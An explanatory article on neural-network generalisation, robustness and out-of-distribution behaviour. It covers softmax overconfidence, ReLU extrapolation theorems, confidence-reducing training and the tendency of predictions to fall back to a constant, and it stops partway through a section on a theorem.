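# How neural networks behave far from their training data, and what this says about generalisation and robustness

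## Generalisation, robustness and inputs far from the training data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the correct answers on a set of examples and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the errors. When training stops, the network is a fixed function from inputs to outputs, called the learned function. An image classifier, for example, takes a grid of pixel values and outputs a score for each class. It accepts any grid of the right size, so even if it was trained only on photographs, it also gives scores for a pencil drawing or the static on an untuned television.

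Researchers study how networks behave on inputs far from the training data mainly under the headings of generalisation, robustness and out-of-distribution behaviour. These terms are easy to confuse, but a network can do well on one and badly on another.

### Four inputs to one classifier

Suppose a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and horse, is trained on labelled photographs. Researchers usually assume that the photographs are independent draws from a probability distribution over images, called the training distribution. Here, that is roughly the distribution of pictures of these animals as the people who built the collection happened to find them.

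Generalisation is performance on new inputs from the training distribution, such as an unseen photograph from the same source as the training photographs. The generalisation gap is the error on such inputs minus the error on the training set. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) writes it as R[f] − R_S[f], where R[f] is the average loss of the function f over the whole distribution and R_S[f] is its average loss on the training set S.

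The gap between training error and test error can be very large, so a perfect fit to the training set is not, on its own, evidence of low error on other data. In the best-known experiment of *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), the researchers replaced every training label with a random one and trained as before. The networks still reached zero training error, but their test error was no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, chance means an error of 90%, the figure the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives for fully random labels, so the gap is 90 percentage points. By contrast, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a network on the true CIFAR-10 labels and measured a test error of 4.96%,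 so its gap was at most about five points.

A pencil sketch of a cat has a correct label, but the distribution of photographs behind the classifier's training data would practically never produce it. The sketch is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one that comes from a different distribution than the training data. Shift robustness is how well accuracy holds on labelled inputs of this kind. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) uses a common formal version of this shift, called covariate shift. Training inputs come from P_train(x) and test inputs come from a different distribution, P_OOD(x), but the rule that attaches labels to inputs, P(y|x), stays the same, so a sketched cat is still labelled as a cat.

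Real classifiers are usually tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories with a validation set of 50,000 images. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, built ImageNet-Sketch to match that validation set in categories and scale, so that researchers can compare accuracy on photographs and drawings of the same things. Recent papers still use it. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) includes it as a strong shift in style, and *DINOv3* (2025), which describes a large vision model, reports a 6% gain on it over DINOv2.

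Adversarial robustness is how well a classifier's predictions hold under the worst change of a stated size to its input. For example, someone with access to the network can compute a change to the pixels of a cat photograph that is too small for a person to notice but makes the classifier answer "dog". With a size limit ε, the classifier passes on a photograph only if it labels every image within distance ε of it correctly. Shift robustness is an average over the new distribution, so rare failures hardly affect it, whereas an attacker searches for them. That is why *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), a paper on the image-and-text model CLIP, reports accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack separately. ImageNet-A is a test set of unmodified photographs that standard classifiers often misclassify, so accuracy on it measures shift robustness, even though researchers describe it as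 "natural adversarial".

Finally, an image can be static, with a random value for every pixel. Static has no correct label, P(y|x) has no sensible meaning for it, and accuracy is undefined. We can study only the network's output, meaning which class gets the highest score and by how much. We can call such an image a "far-off input", along with others as remote from the data, such as a photograph with every pixel value multiplied by a thousand.

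### From scores to confidence

The raw score that a classifier gives a class is a logit. Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so that with logits a₁, a₂ and a₃ class i gets

pᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + exp(a₃)).

Suppose a network's logits for a photograph are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for horse. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Confidence is the largest probability, 84.4%.

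The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. Logits of −4, −6 and −7 give the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1, so an image that scores badly for every class can still be classified as a cat with 84.4% confidence. The formula has no output for "none of these". The probabilities must add up to one, so with three classes the confidence cannot fall below a third. Doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 2 also doubles their differences, which raises the confidence to 98% without changing the order of the classes.

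Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed to the fast-growing exponential in the softmax as a reason why classifiers are so often confident and wrong. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its mean confidence was 91%. Their CIFAR-10 network averaged 77% on noise. Neither number can be a probability of being right, since noise has no correct label. But confidence still tended to be lower on out-of-distribution inputs than on correctly classified ones. A randomly chosen test digit got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time, and a CIFAR-10 picture did so 97% of the time. So although the absolute confidence of these small 2016 networks was misleading, it was quite useful for comparing inputs. Kang and colleagues later argued that the drop in confidence may be one instance of a more general pattern.

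### Three ways of being out of distribution

A sketch and a screen of static are both out-of-distribution (OOD), but there is little reason to expect a network to treat them alike. In a short forum note, *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes*, Maxime Riché separates several OOD cases and offers a guess about each. He cites one paper in support of one of them and reports no experiments of his own. The division is still useful, and three of his cases cover most of what matters.

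Some inputs, such as static, contain no information that the network can extract. Riché guesses that outputs then move towards some baseline, because a network that has learned to disregard uninformative data may keep doing so far from the training set. This is the case for which he has a citation, to Kang and colleagues, who found that predictions often approach a constant as inputs become less like the training data.

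Other inputs carry plenty of information but have a feature whose value lies outside the training range, such as a cat that fills far more of the frame than any cat in training. Riché suspects that the network keeps behaving as it does at the edge of that range. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) trained more than 2,000 models, using 17 approaches, to identify properties such as size, shape and colour in images, and kept some values of those properties out of the training set. For instance, models trained on small and medium-sized objects and tested on large ones tended to predict a size within the training range. The models were still fairly accurate about the other properties when only one was out of range. These results support Riché's guess only loosely, because the predictions fell within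 the training range but not necessarily at its edge, and all four image sets were simple compared with ordinary photographs.

An input's features can also all be familiar when only their combination is new, which Riché calls "inner OOD". In an example from Schott and colleagues, a network is trained on small hearts and large squares, then tested on large hearts and small squares. Riché guesses that the network will blend its behaviours for the nearest familiar cases. The models of 2021 mostly struggled with this test too. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that success on new combinations depends on the variety of combinations in the training set, not on the amount of data. The large pretrained models DINO and CLIP did better than chance on their tests but were still imperfect.

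Riché expects all of these guesses to fail for some inputs. Another of his regimes covers inputs for which the network's learned rules of thumb don't work. He says adversarial search can find such inputs, as can moving extremely far from the training data. The categories also overlap. For example, a sketch of a cat has no fur colour to extract, has harder edges than most photographs, and combines a cat's outline with a blank white background.

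### Why the training data leave the rest open

None of these guesses follows from the training data, because infinitely many functions agree on the training examples and differ elsewhere. The practical version of this problem is called underspecification. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad) defines it as the existence of several models that have the same accuracy on familiar data but differ in other ways that matter, such as out-of-distribution (OOD) performance.

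Training data from one range may not determine the right answers outside it, as Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) show in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*. Between −π and π, the sine function and its degree-nine Taylor polynomial are nearly the same. Outside that range they diverge, and at 3π the sine is 0 while the polynomial is about 796. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on the sine inside the range and tested it between π and 3π. Its error was 0.3% inside and 155.9% outside, on a scale where always answering zero would score 100%. They then trained an identical network with sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, and its error was 0.3% both inside and outside. The second network did well outside the range because its inputs already contained the assumption that the pattern repeats. If the true function had been the polynomial, the same predictions outside the range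 would have had an error of 99.8%.

They also prove a limit on how reliably data from the window can distinguish between two candidate processes. Suppose the processes have a root-mean-square difference of at most ε inside the window, and n observations there carry random noise of size σ. Then no test using only those observations can pick the right candidate, whichever it is, with probability above Φ(√n·ε/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and n = 100, the limit is 69%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Ten thousand observations would raise the limit to almost 100% for that pair, but there are always other pairs that agree more closely inside the window and diverge just as much outside it.

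### Two networks with the same training run

*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) proves with a short construction that knowing the whole training run, including the path the weights took, is not enough either.

Start with a network F(w, x), where w stands for the weights and x for the input. Pick a held-out input x*, any input that is not in the training set. Choose a function ψ(x) that is zero and flat at every training input but not zero at x*: a bump that misses all the training points. Choose also a function φ(w) of the weights whose value at the end of training differs from its value at the start. Define a new network

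G(w, x) = F(w, x) + ψ(x)·φ(w).

Both networks start from the same weights. At a training input ψ is zero, so the extra term is zero whatever the weights are, and F and G give the same output when their weights are equal. The derivative of the extra term with respect to the weights is ψ(x) times the derivative of φ, so it is also zero at training inputs. Gradient descent computes each change to the weights only from the outputs on the training inputs and their derivatives with respect to the weights. The two networks therefore have the same weights after every step, and their losses are equal throughout training. At x*, however, the change in output over training differs between F and G by ψ(x*) times the change in φ.

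In the animal classifier example, suppose F ends training with the logits 4, 2 and 1 on an unseen photograph of a cat. G adds the extra term to the cat logit, with ψ equal to −1 at that photograph and φ rising from 0 to 5 during training. G then has the logits −1, 2 and 1, so it answers dog with a confidence of about 71%. Nothing in the record of the training run shows which network is right, and the photograph can be an ordinary draw from the training distribution.

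The theorem shows that we cannot infer a network's output at a new point from the training run alone. It does not show that real training produces such bumps, and nobody would build G in practice. A held-out test set avoids this problem for averages, because the average error on a random sample of photographs estimates the average error on all photographs from the same source, without any assumption about the network. It gives no such guarantee for a single photograph, or for sketches and static.

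Predicting those outputs requires an assumption about the network, usually that it is smooth. F and G are both smooth in the mathematical sense of having derivatives of every order, but the useful assumption is a limit on how fast the function varies, which rules out tall, narrow bumps. The limit can be placed, for example, on the function's Lipschitz constant (the largest ratio of output change to input change) or on its Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs).

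Litman and Guo use an assumption of this sort to bound the part of the test behaviour that the training points leave undetermined. They assume that the data lie on a surface of dimension d within the space of all images, and that the network has m well-controlled derivatives along it, with m greater than d/2. The bound then shrinks roughly as n^−(m/d − 1/2), where n is the number of training points. With ten times the data, it falls by 90% when d = 2 and m = 3, but by only about 20% when d = 20 and m = 12. Litman and Guo accept that the result is useful only when m is much larger than d. It also covers only points on the surface where the data lie, so it does not apply to static.

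Smoothness constrains the output less as distance from the training data grows. If the Lipschitz constant is 2, the output at a distance of 0.1 from a training point can differ from the output there by at most 0.2. At a distance of 100 it can differ by 200, which rules out almost nothing. The sine and the polynomial are both smooth, so smoothness is not enough to decide between them.

Finding out what networks do far from their training data requires studying how they are built and how they behave in experiments. Near the data, the open questions are how smooth trained networks are, and whether smoother ones have lower test error or resist attack better. A more practical question is whether researchers can use a measurement taken during training to predict how well a network will generalise, before trying it on a test set. Litman and Guo claim they can estimate the loss on new data using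 only the gradients from a single training run. An older proposal uses the mutual information between the input and the network's activations, which is the number of bits that knowing one gives about the other.

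## Why ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines and grow confident

Many networks get all their non-linearity from one component, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results to a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Because the component is so simple, researchers can prove what such a network does very far from its training data, almost regardless of what the data were.

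### Linear regions

Take a network with one input, x, and two hidden units. The first unit outputs max(0, x − 1), the second outputs max(0, 2 − x), and the network outputs three times the first plus the second. Below x = 1 only the second unit is active, so the output is 2 − x. Between 1 and 2 both are active, so the output is 3(x − 1) + (2 − x) = 2x − 1. Above 2 only the first is active, so the output is 3(x − 1) = 3x − 3. The graph is three straight pieces joined end to end, and the outer two go on forever.

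Larger networks work the same way. For any input, some units are active and the rest output zero. As long as that pattern stays the same, every layer just multiplies by fixed weights and adds fixed constants, and a chain of such steps collapses into a single one. On all inputs with the same pattern the logits are therefore

f(x) = Vx + a,

where the matrix V has one row per class and a holds one constant per class. A set of inputs like this is a linear region. Each hidden unit contributes one flat boundary to it, so the region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A network with N hidden ReLU units has at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite, though it can be enormous. Convolutional layers, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling keep this structure, so the description fits many image classifiers.

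### From straight lines to near-certainty

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used these regions to prove that a ReLU classifier becomes arbitrarily confident in almost every direction. They multiply an input x by a growing factor α, which moves it along a ray from the origin. For an image, this brightens every pixel by the same factor.

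The ray must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. Each region is convex, so if it contains two points of the ray, it contains everything between them. The ray therefore cannot return to a region it has left, and since there are only finitely many regions, it can change regions only finitely many times.

In that last region V and a are fixed, so the logit of class k at the point αx is α⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ. Here vₖ is row k of V, and ⟨vₖ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of its entries with those of x. Each logit is now a straight line in α. Let k* be the class whose line has the steepest upward slope. Its lead over another class l is

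α(⟨vₖ*, x⟩ − ⟨vₗ, x⟩) + aₖ* − aₗ.

The bracket is positive, so the lead grows without limit, whatever the constants are. Softmax gives class k* a probability of 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−lead)), where the sum runs over the other classes. Every term in the sum shrinks to zero, so the confidence tends to 1.

The argument works only if a single class has the steepest slope. If the two leading classes had identical rows in V, they would tie in every direction and the confidence might never exceed 50%. The theorem therefore assumes that V has no two identical rows in any region. Different rows can still tie, but only on a flat slice of the input space with zero volume, so the result holds for "almost every" direction. Hein and colleagues think identical rows are hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. But they have no proof that training avoids them, and networks do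 sometimes fall back towards a constant output far from the data.

Suppose the gap between a two-class network's logits is 0.2a + 0.1 when the input is scaled by a. The confidence is then 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), so increasing a raises the confidence without adding any information about the input. At a = 1 the gap is 0.3 and the confidence is about 0.57. At a = 10 the gap is 2.1 and the confidence is 0.89, and at a = 50 the gap is 10.1 and the confidence is 0.99996.

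Confidence need not rise steadily along the ray, because the theorem only describes what happens as a grows large. If the gap were 0.2a − 3, the network would start out 94% confident in the other class, drop to 50% at a = 15, and reach 99.9% confidence in the opposite answer at a = 50.

Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all the logits by a fixed number. The network still becomes just as confident, but at a larger scale. With a divisor of 10, the first network in the example would reach a confidence of 0.99996 at a scale of about 505.

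Hendrycks and Gimpel had pointed to the exponential in the softmax as a cause of overconfidence, but the softmax is not enough on its own. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points. Far from all of those points the bumps fade, the logits all approach zero, and the same softmax gives every class nearly the same probability. Their bound even gives a distance. For K classes, every probability is within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training point is at least

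(1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

where γ sets how narrow the bumps are and A measures how much their weights differ between classes. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, every probability lies between 9% and 11% at any distance beyond about 2.6.

### Does this matter for real images?

Pixel values have a maximum, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. If the values run from 0 to 1, most photographs multiplied by 50 are no longer images. Hein and colleagues accept that their theorem does not directly apply to bounded inputs. They argue that the problem still matters for images, based on experiments with four networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes).

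They took random noise and searched for the smallest scaling factor that brought the confidence to 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for the MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then clipped the scaled pixel values to the permitted range, and the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images. This is good evidence that overconfidence occurs inside the range of valid images, but the theorem doesn't explain this overconfidence, because clipping takes the image off the ray. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the clipped values are at the maximum, so the image is mostly white.

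The networks were less confident on unscaled noise. On smoothed noise, mean confidence was 46% for the MNIST network and 82.5% for the CIFAR-10 network. Hendrycks and Gimpel had measured about twice the MNIST figure, using a different digit classifier and different noise. But when Hein and colleagues searched near each noise image, changing pixel values by up to 0.3, they raised mean confidence to 100% on all four networks.

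Some inputs, such as time, have no natural maximum. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) analyses models that predict a patient's diagnosis at a later time, and reports that the predicted probabilities already reach their limiting values a few years beyond the observed data. In tests of two-class models, *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) found that every fully connected ReLU network gave extreme probabilities on out-of-distribution inputs, while a Gaussian process classifier, which predicts from similarity to the training points, stayed near 50%.

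### Training for low confidence

Hein and colleagues proposed a remedy called adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET). Half of each training batch consists of ordinary labelled images. The other half is noise, made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result. For each noise image, an algorithm takes 40 small steps to find a nearby image on which the network is especially confident. Training adds a penalty for that confidence to the usual classification loss. The penalty is smallest when the network gives every class equal probability, such as 10% each with ten classes.

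| Training set | Test error, normal → ACET | Confidence on test images | Confidence on noise | Confidence on worst nearby noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51% → 0.66% | 99.1% → 98.6% | 46.3% → 10.0% | 100% → 16.2% |
| SVHN | 3.53% → 3.52% | 98.0% → 97.8% | 72.0% → 10.0% | 100% → 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.87% → 8.44% | 94.9% → 94.8% | 82.5% → 10.0% | 100% → 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.97% → 32.24% | 75.1% → 72.8% | 61.4% → 1.0% | 100% → 1.3% |

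Test error hardly moved, so the networks' behaviour on noise could change almost completely without much effect on generalisation. The search was necessary, because when Hein and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network on noise without it, confidence fell to 10% on plain noise but stayed at 98.5% on the worst nearby noise.

These gains were largest on the kind of image that ACET trains on, and the benefit for real pictures from other collections was uneven. The CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on house numbers fell from 80.0% to 26.3%, but on CIFAR-100 pictures it stayed at 76.4%, and on photographs of classrooms it rose from 73.8% to 74.5%. The MNIST network's highest confidence on grey versions of CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. Its mean confidence on handwritten letters fell only from 82.1% to 75.2%, which is partly reasonable, since an "o" can look just like a zero.

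The theorem also applies to networks trained with ACET, because they are still ReLU networks. The ACET network for CIFAR-10 became 99.9% confident on noise scaled up by a median factor of 45.3. The median factor was 3 × 10¹⁵ for MNIST, which is too large to occur in practice, but only 9.9 for CIFAR-100. Even when the scaled values were clipped to the valid range, the SVHN network was overconfident on half of the images.

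### Changing the architecture

Hein and colleagues concluded that only a different architecture could fully solve the problem, and later researchers found several that do. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class and proves that its probability dominates those of the original classes far from the data. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines the classifier with a second network that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and proves that the combination becomes less confident farther from the data.

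Another approach is to average over many plausible sets of weights. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes the overconfidence mainly to the usual practice of choosing a single set and ignoring uncertainty about it. With averaging, confidence depends on the expected logit gap divided by a measure of its uncertainty. Both grow in proportion to the scale of the input, so their ratio levels off. But *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) notes that confidence then settles at a constant below 1, which may still be far too high.

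The proof does not apply to many current networks because they use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. This largely cancels the effect of multiplying the input by a large number. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single such layer keeps the expected output bounded for every input, provided the network is infinitely wide and trained to convergence. They also showed that without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit.

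Ziomek and colleagues also tested ordinary networks on predicting a structural property of proteins larger than any in the training set. Networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variance and those without it explained 31%, although the two kinds performed almost equally on proteins of familiar size. Ziomek and colleagues do not claim that bounded predictions are correct. In classifiers, bounding the logits may not prevent overconfidence, because a gap of only 10 between the logits of two classes gives a confidence of 99.995%.

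### When a straight line is the right answer

The linear pieces matter just as much when a network predicts a quantity instead of a class. The regions argument shows that the output along a ray eventually becomes a straight line, but not how far from the data this happens.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved how quickly ReLU networks with one hidden layer become linear away from the origin. They assumed the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealised setting in which the network is infinitely wide and training takes infinitely small steps. Along any direction from the origin, the slope of the output approaches a constant, and its deviation from that constant is at most proportional to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. They also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths, and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside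 the training range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variance, so in practice the predictions became straight almost immediately.

A network like this can be accurate far from its training data only if the true function is nearly straight along each ray from the origin. In the experiments, networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They succeeded on linear functions and, with suitable training settings, on the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which has corners but is straight along every such ray.

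Even when the target function is linear, a ReLU network needs the right training data to extrapolate correctly. The network can have one slope for positive x and another for negative x, so data from the positive side alone cannot distinguish the function x from |x|. Xu and colleagues proved that the network converges to the correct linear function everywhere as the training set grows, provided the data cover every direction from the origin. In theory, 2d examples are enough for d inputs, if there is one on each side of the origin along each of d perpendicular axes. In experiments, errors were much larger when the researchers allowed only positive values for some inputs or held one input constant. They suggest that missing directions could be one reason why spurious correlations hurt extrapolation. For example, if every camel in a set of photographs stands in a desert, the data lack some combinations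 of features.

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted networks to x² on the interval from −3 to 3. Near x = 3 the slope of x² is about 6. Beyond the interval, a ReLU network continues with roughly that slope, predicting about 6x − 9. The error is then x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)². At x = 6 the prediction is 27 instead of 36, and at x = 30 it is 171 instead of 900.

Networks with other activation functions fail differently. Sigmoid units level off in both directions, and the output of Rocha and colleagues' sigmoid network flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Units that use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, level off in only one direction. The output of their GELU network grew on both sides because about half of its units were still active on each side. At x = 200 it predicted about 1,100, where the true value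 is 40,000. Of 15 GELU networks, 14 grew on both sides. In the other one, every unit levelled off on the same side, so the output settled at a constant there. The high-confidence theorem has to exclude the same kind of flat outer region in a classifier.

Rocha and colleagues contrast this with |x|, which a ReLU network can represent exactly. A network trained on an interval containing the corner at zero extrapolates with essentially no error. But a network can fail to extrapolate even a function it can represent. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the training data cover only three of them, the data contain no information about where the other corners are.

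Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about runaway errors to networks that predict an unbounded quantity and have no normalisation layers. They argue more broadly that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data, and that an approximation fitted to the data is valid only where there were data to calibrate it.

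### How far approximations can reach

A fitted approximation can sometimes be accurate outside the training range, so that thesis is too strong if it rules this out. *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) proves that for some functions the error beyond the data shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, even though the model never contains the exact function.

Adcock and colleagues mainly assume that the target function is holomorphic, meaning that it extends to complex inputs and is differentiable there. This is much stronger than ordinary smoothness. The values of a holomorphic function on a short interval determine it wherever it extends, so the data contain information about distant points, at least in principle. The function |x| is not holomorphic because it has a corner, although it is one of the easiest targets for a ReLU network. They also assume a limit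 on the function's size over the complex region, and their results for functions of very many variables require the function to be increasingly smooth in the later variables.

The training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 in each variable, and the test inputs can have any distribution between −ω and ω. With m noise-free training examples, the largest error over the test range falls roughly as m^(1−1/p), up to logarithmic factors, for some p between 0 and 1. A smaller p means faster improvement. The guarantee holds when the function satisfies a decay condition on its later variables and

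ω + √(ω² − 1) < (1 + S)^(p/(2−p)),

where S is larger for functions that extend further into the complex numbers.

One of the test functions has 32 variables and S of about 1.24. If the error is to fall as fast as 1/m, then p = 1/2 and the guarantee extends only to ω = 1.04, which is 4% beyond the training range. Letting the error fall more slowly raises this limit, but never past about 1.343. The function is well behaved up to ω = 3, and in experiments with a practical polynomial method the error was still falling at ω = 1.8, so the condition is probably stricter than it needs to be. When later variables matter less and less, the theory also allows the test range to widen without limit from one variable to the next.

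The theorem for neural networks applies to a special design with tanh units, another smooth activation. The design depends on ω and restricts the hidden weights to preset values that make the network closely imitate a polynomial. It avoids the straight-line behaviour that Xu and colleagues described because the fitted polynomial continues to curve outside the training range.

Adcock and colleagues also trained standard tanh networks, with no information about ω, on a formula for an electrical circuit with six inputs. Ten times as much data cut the error by about 60% within the training range and by about 35% at ω = 1.3. Their theory does not yet explain why a standard network does this well.

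## When predictions fall back to a constant

In many experiments on images, a network's outputs become more moderate as the images become less familiar, even though a ReLU network that continues in straight lines should give extreme outputs far from its training data. Kang and colleagues hypothesise that when a network's inputs have many dimensions, its predictions on OOD inputs tend to move towards a constant. They add that this constant is often close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input.

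### The best guess without an input

They call that guess the optimal constant solution (OCS). To find it, replace the network with a fixed output f and choose the value with the lowest average loss over the N training labels:

f* = argmin (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ).

The inputs do not appear in this formula, so the OCS depends only on the labels and the loss function L.

| Loss | Network's output | Loss on one example with label y | OCS |
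|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | A probability for each class | −log of the probability of class y | The share of each class in the training set |
| Squared error | A number f | (y − f)² | The mean of the training labels |
| Gaussian likelihood | A mean μ and a standard deviation σ | log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ² | The mean and standard deviation of the training labels |

Suppose the animal classifier's training set is 50% cats, 30% dogs and 20% horses. Always predicting those percentages gives an average cross-entropy of 1.03, the lowest of any constant prediction, compared with 1.10 for equal probabilities. For a network that estimates ages from photographs of people aged 20, 30 and 70, the OCS under squared error is 40. Under Gaussian likelihood, it is a mean of 40 with a standard deviation of about 22, a very uncertain prediction.

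The OCS has low confidence only if the training labels are spread across several classes. If 98% of the training photographs showed cats, a network that had fallen back to its OCS would classify static as a cat with 98% confidence.

A simpler possibility is that the outputs shrink towards zero. In a classifier with equally common classes, logits of zero give every class the same probability, which is also the OCS, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Kang and colleagues therefore looked at networks trained with Gaussian likelihood on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the pictures, the predicted variance rose towards the OCS instead of shrinking to zero.

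### Testing the hypothesis

In their main experiments, Kang and colleagues used eight datasets to compare predictions on ordinary test data with predictions on shifted data. They tested ImageNet classifiers on drawings and other artistic renditions, CIFAR-10 classifiers on corrupted pictures, and a network trained on skin images from one country on images from another. The other five datasets were face photographs, pictures of household objects, two collections with new subtypes of familiar classes, and Amazon reviews by new users. The image models were convolutional networks, and the review model was a transformer. The experiments covered all three losses in the table.

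The "OOD score" measures how unusual each test set is. It comes from a simple classifier trained to tell the test examples apart from the training data, and it is the average probability that this classifier gives to the correct answer on the test set. The score is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. For images, the classifier was linear and used features from a network already trained on ImageNet.

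They then measured the distance between the predictions and the OCS. For predicted probabilities p and an OCS of q, the distance was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when p and q are the same. For squared error, it was the average squared difference. The distance tended to fall as the OOD score rose, and this trend was fairly consistent across the losses, architectures and types of shift.

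Kang and colleagues point out weaknesses in both measurements. The OOD score rises with any difference between the training and test sets, including harmless ones. If the test set contained only the black cats from the training set, the score would be high, even though the network would probably classify them well.

Comparing test sets by their distance to the OCS is informative only if they have similar proportions of each label. For a classifier trained on 90% cats and 10% horses, a fully confident answer of "cat" is 0.11 from the OCS, while an equally confident "horse" is 2.30 away. A test set with more cats would therefore look closer to the OCS even if the network were no less certain.

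The evidence for transformers is also limited. The only transformer tested was DistilBERT, a small, older language model. To strengthen the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that it misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the predictions towards the OCS.

The trend also doesn't mean that predictions reach the OCS. For CIFAR-10 the OCS is 10% for each class, but Hendrycks and Gimpel, and later Hein and colleagues, tested networks on noise and found them far more confident than that.

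### How the input loses its influence

Each layer of a network multiplies the incoming representation by a weight matrix W and adds a vector of constants, the biases. A trained weight matrix may amplify a few directions strongly and the rest hardly at all. Suppose W multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.1. It turns (3, 0.2) into (6, 0.02), but it turns (0.2, 3), which has the same length, into (0.4, 0.3), which is about a twelfth as long as the first result. If several layers shrink the representation in this way, the input has very little influence on the output and the biases determine it.

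Kang and colleagues looked for each step of this process in a four-layer network for handwritten digits and a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10. In the later layers, the weighted representations became shorter as the rotation or noise increased, and the effect grew with depth. A smaller share of each representation also lay along the directions that the weights amplify most.

"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" also calculates what the network would output if the representation at a late layer were zero, so that only the biases contributed. The result was close to the optimal constant solution (OCS), the fixed output that minimises average training loss, for both a classifier and a network trained with squared error. The same trends appeared in a 50-layer ImageNet network, and in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

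Work on OOD detection has found related patterns. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) found that OOD inputs of bounded size concentrate near a single point in a trained network's feature space. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025), researchers trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with only two features so they could plot them, and pictures of house numbers landed near the origin. *DAVIS* (2026) reports that the mean, standard deviation and maximum of most features are lower for OOD images than for familiar ones.

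Short representations can cause a detector to mistake OOD images for familiar ones. One common detection method uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a representation is from those of the training data, relative to their spread. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) progressively shortened the representations of OOD images. Once these were half their original length, the detector classified every OOD image as familiar. It still did so when their length was zero and they contained no information about the images. Rescaling all representations to the same length improved detection. However, according to the paper, these findings conflict with basic assumptions behind detectors that rely on length, and such detectors may need special training to work.

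### What the theorem shows

Kang and colleagues also analysed a simplified classifier with two classes, L layers of ReLU units and no biases. Such a network is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by a positive constant multiplies its output by a power of that constant. They assume that inputs have length at most 1 and that training takes infinitely small steps. They also assume that training converges, up to overall scale, to the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct class.

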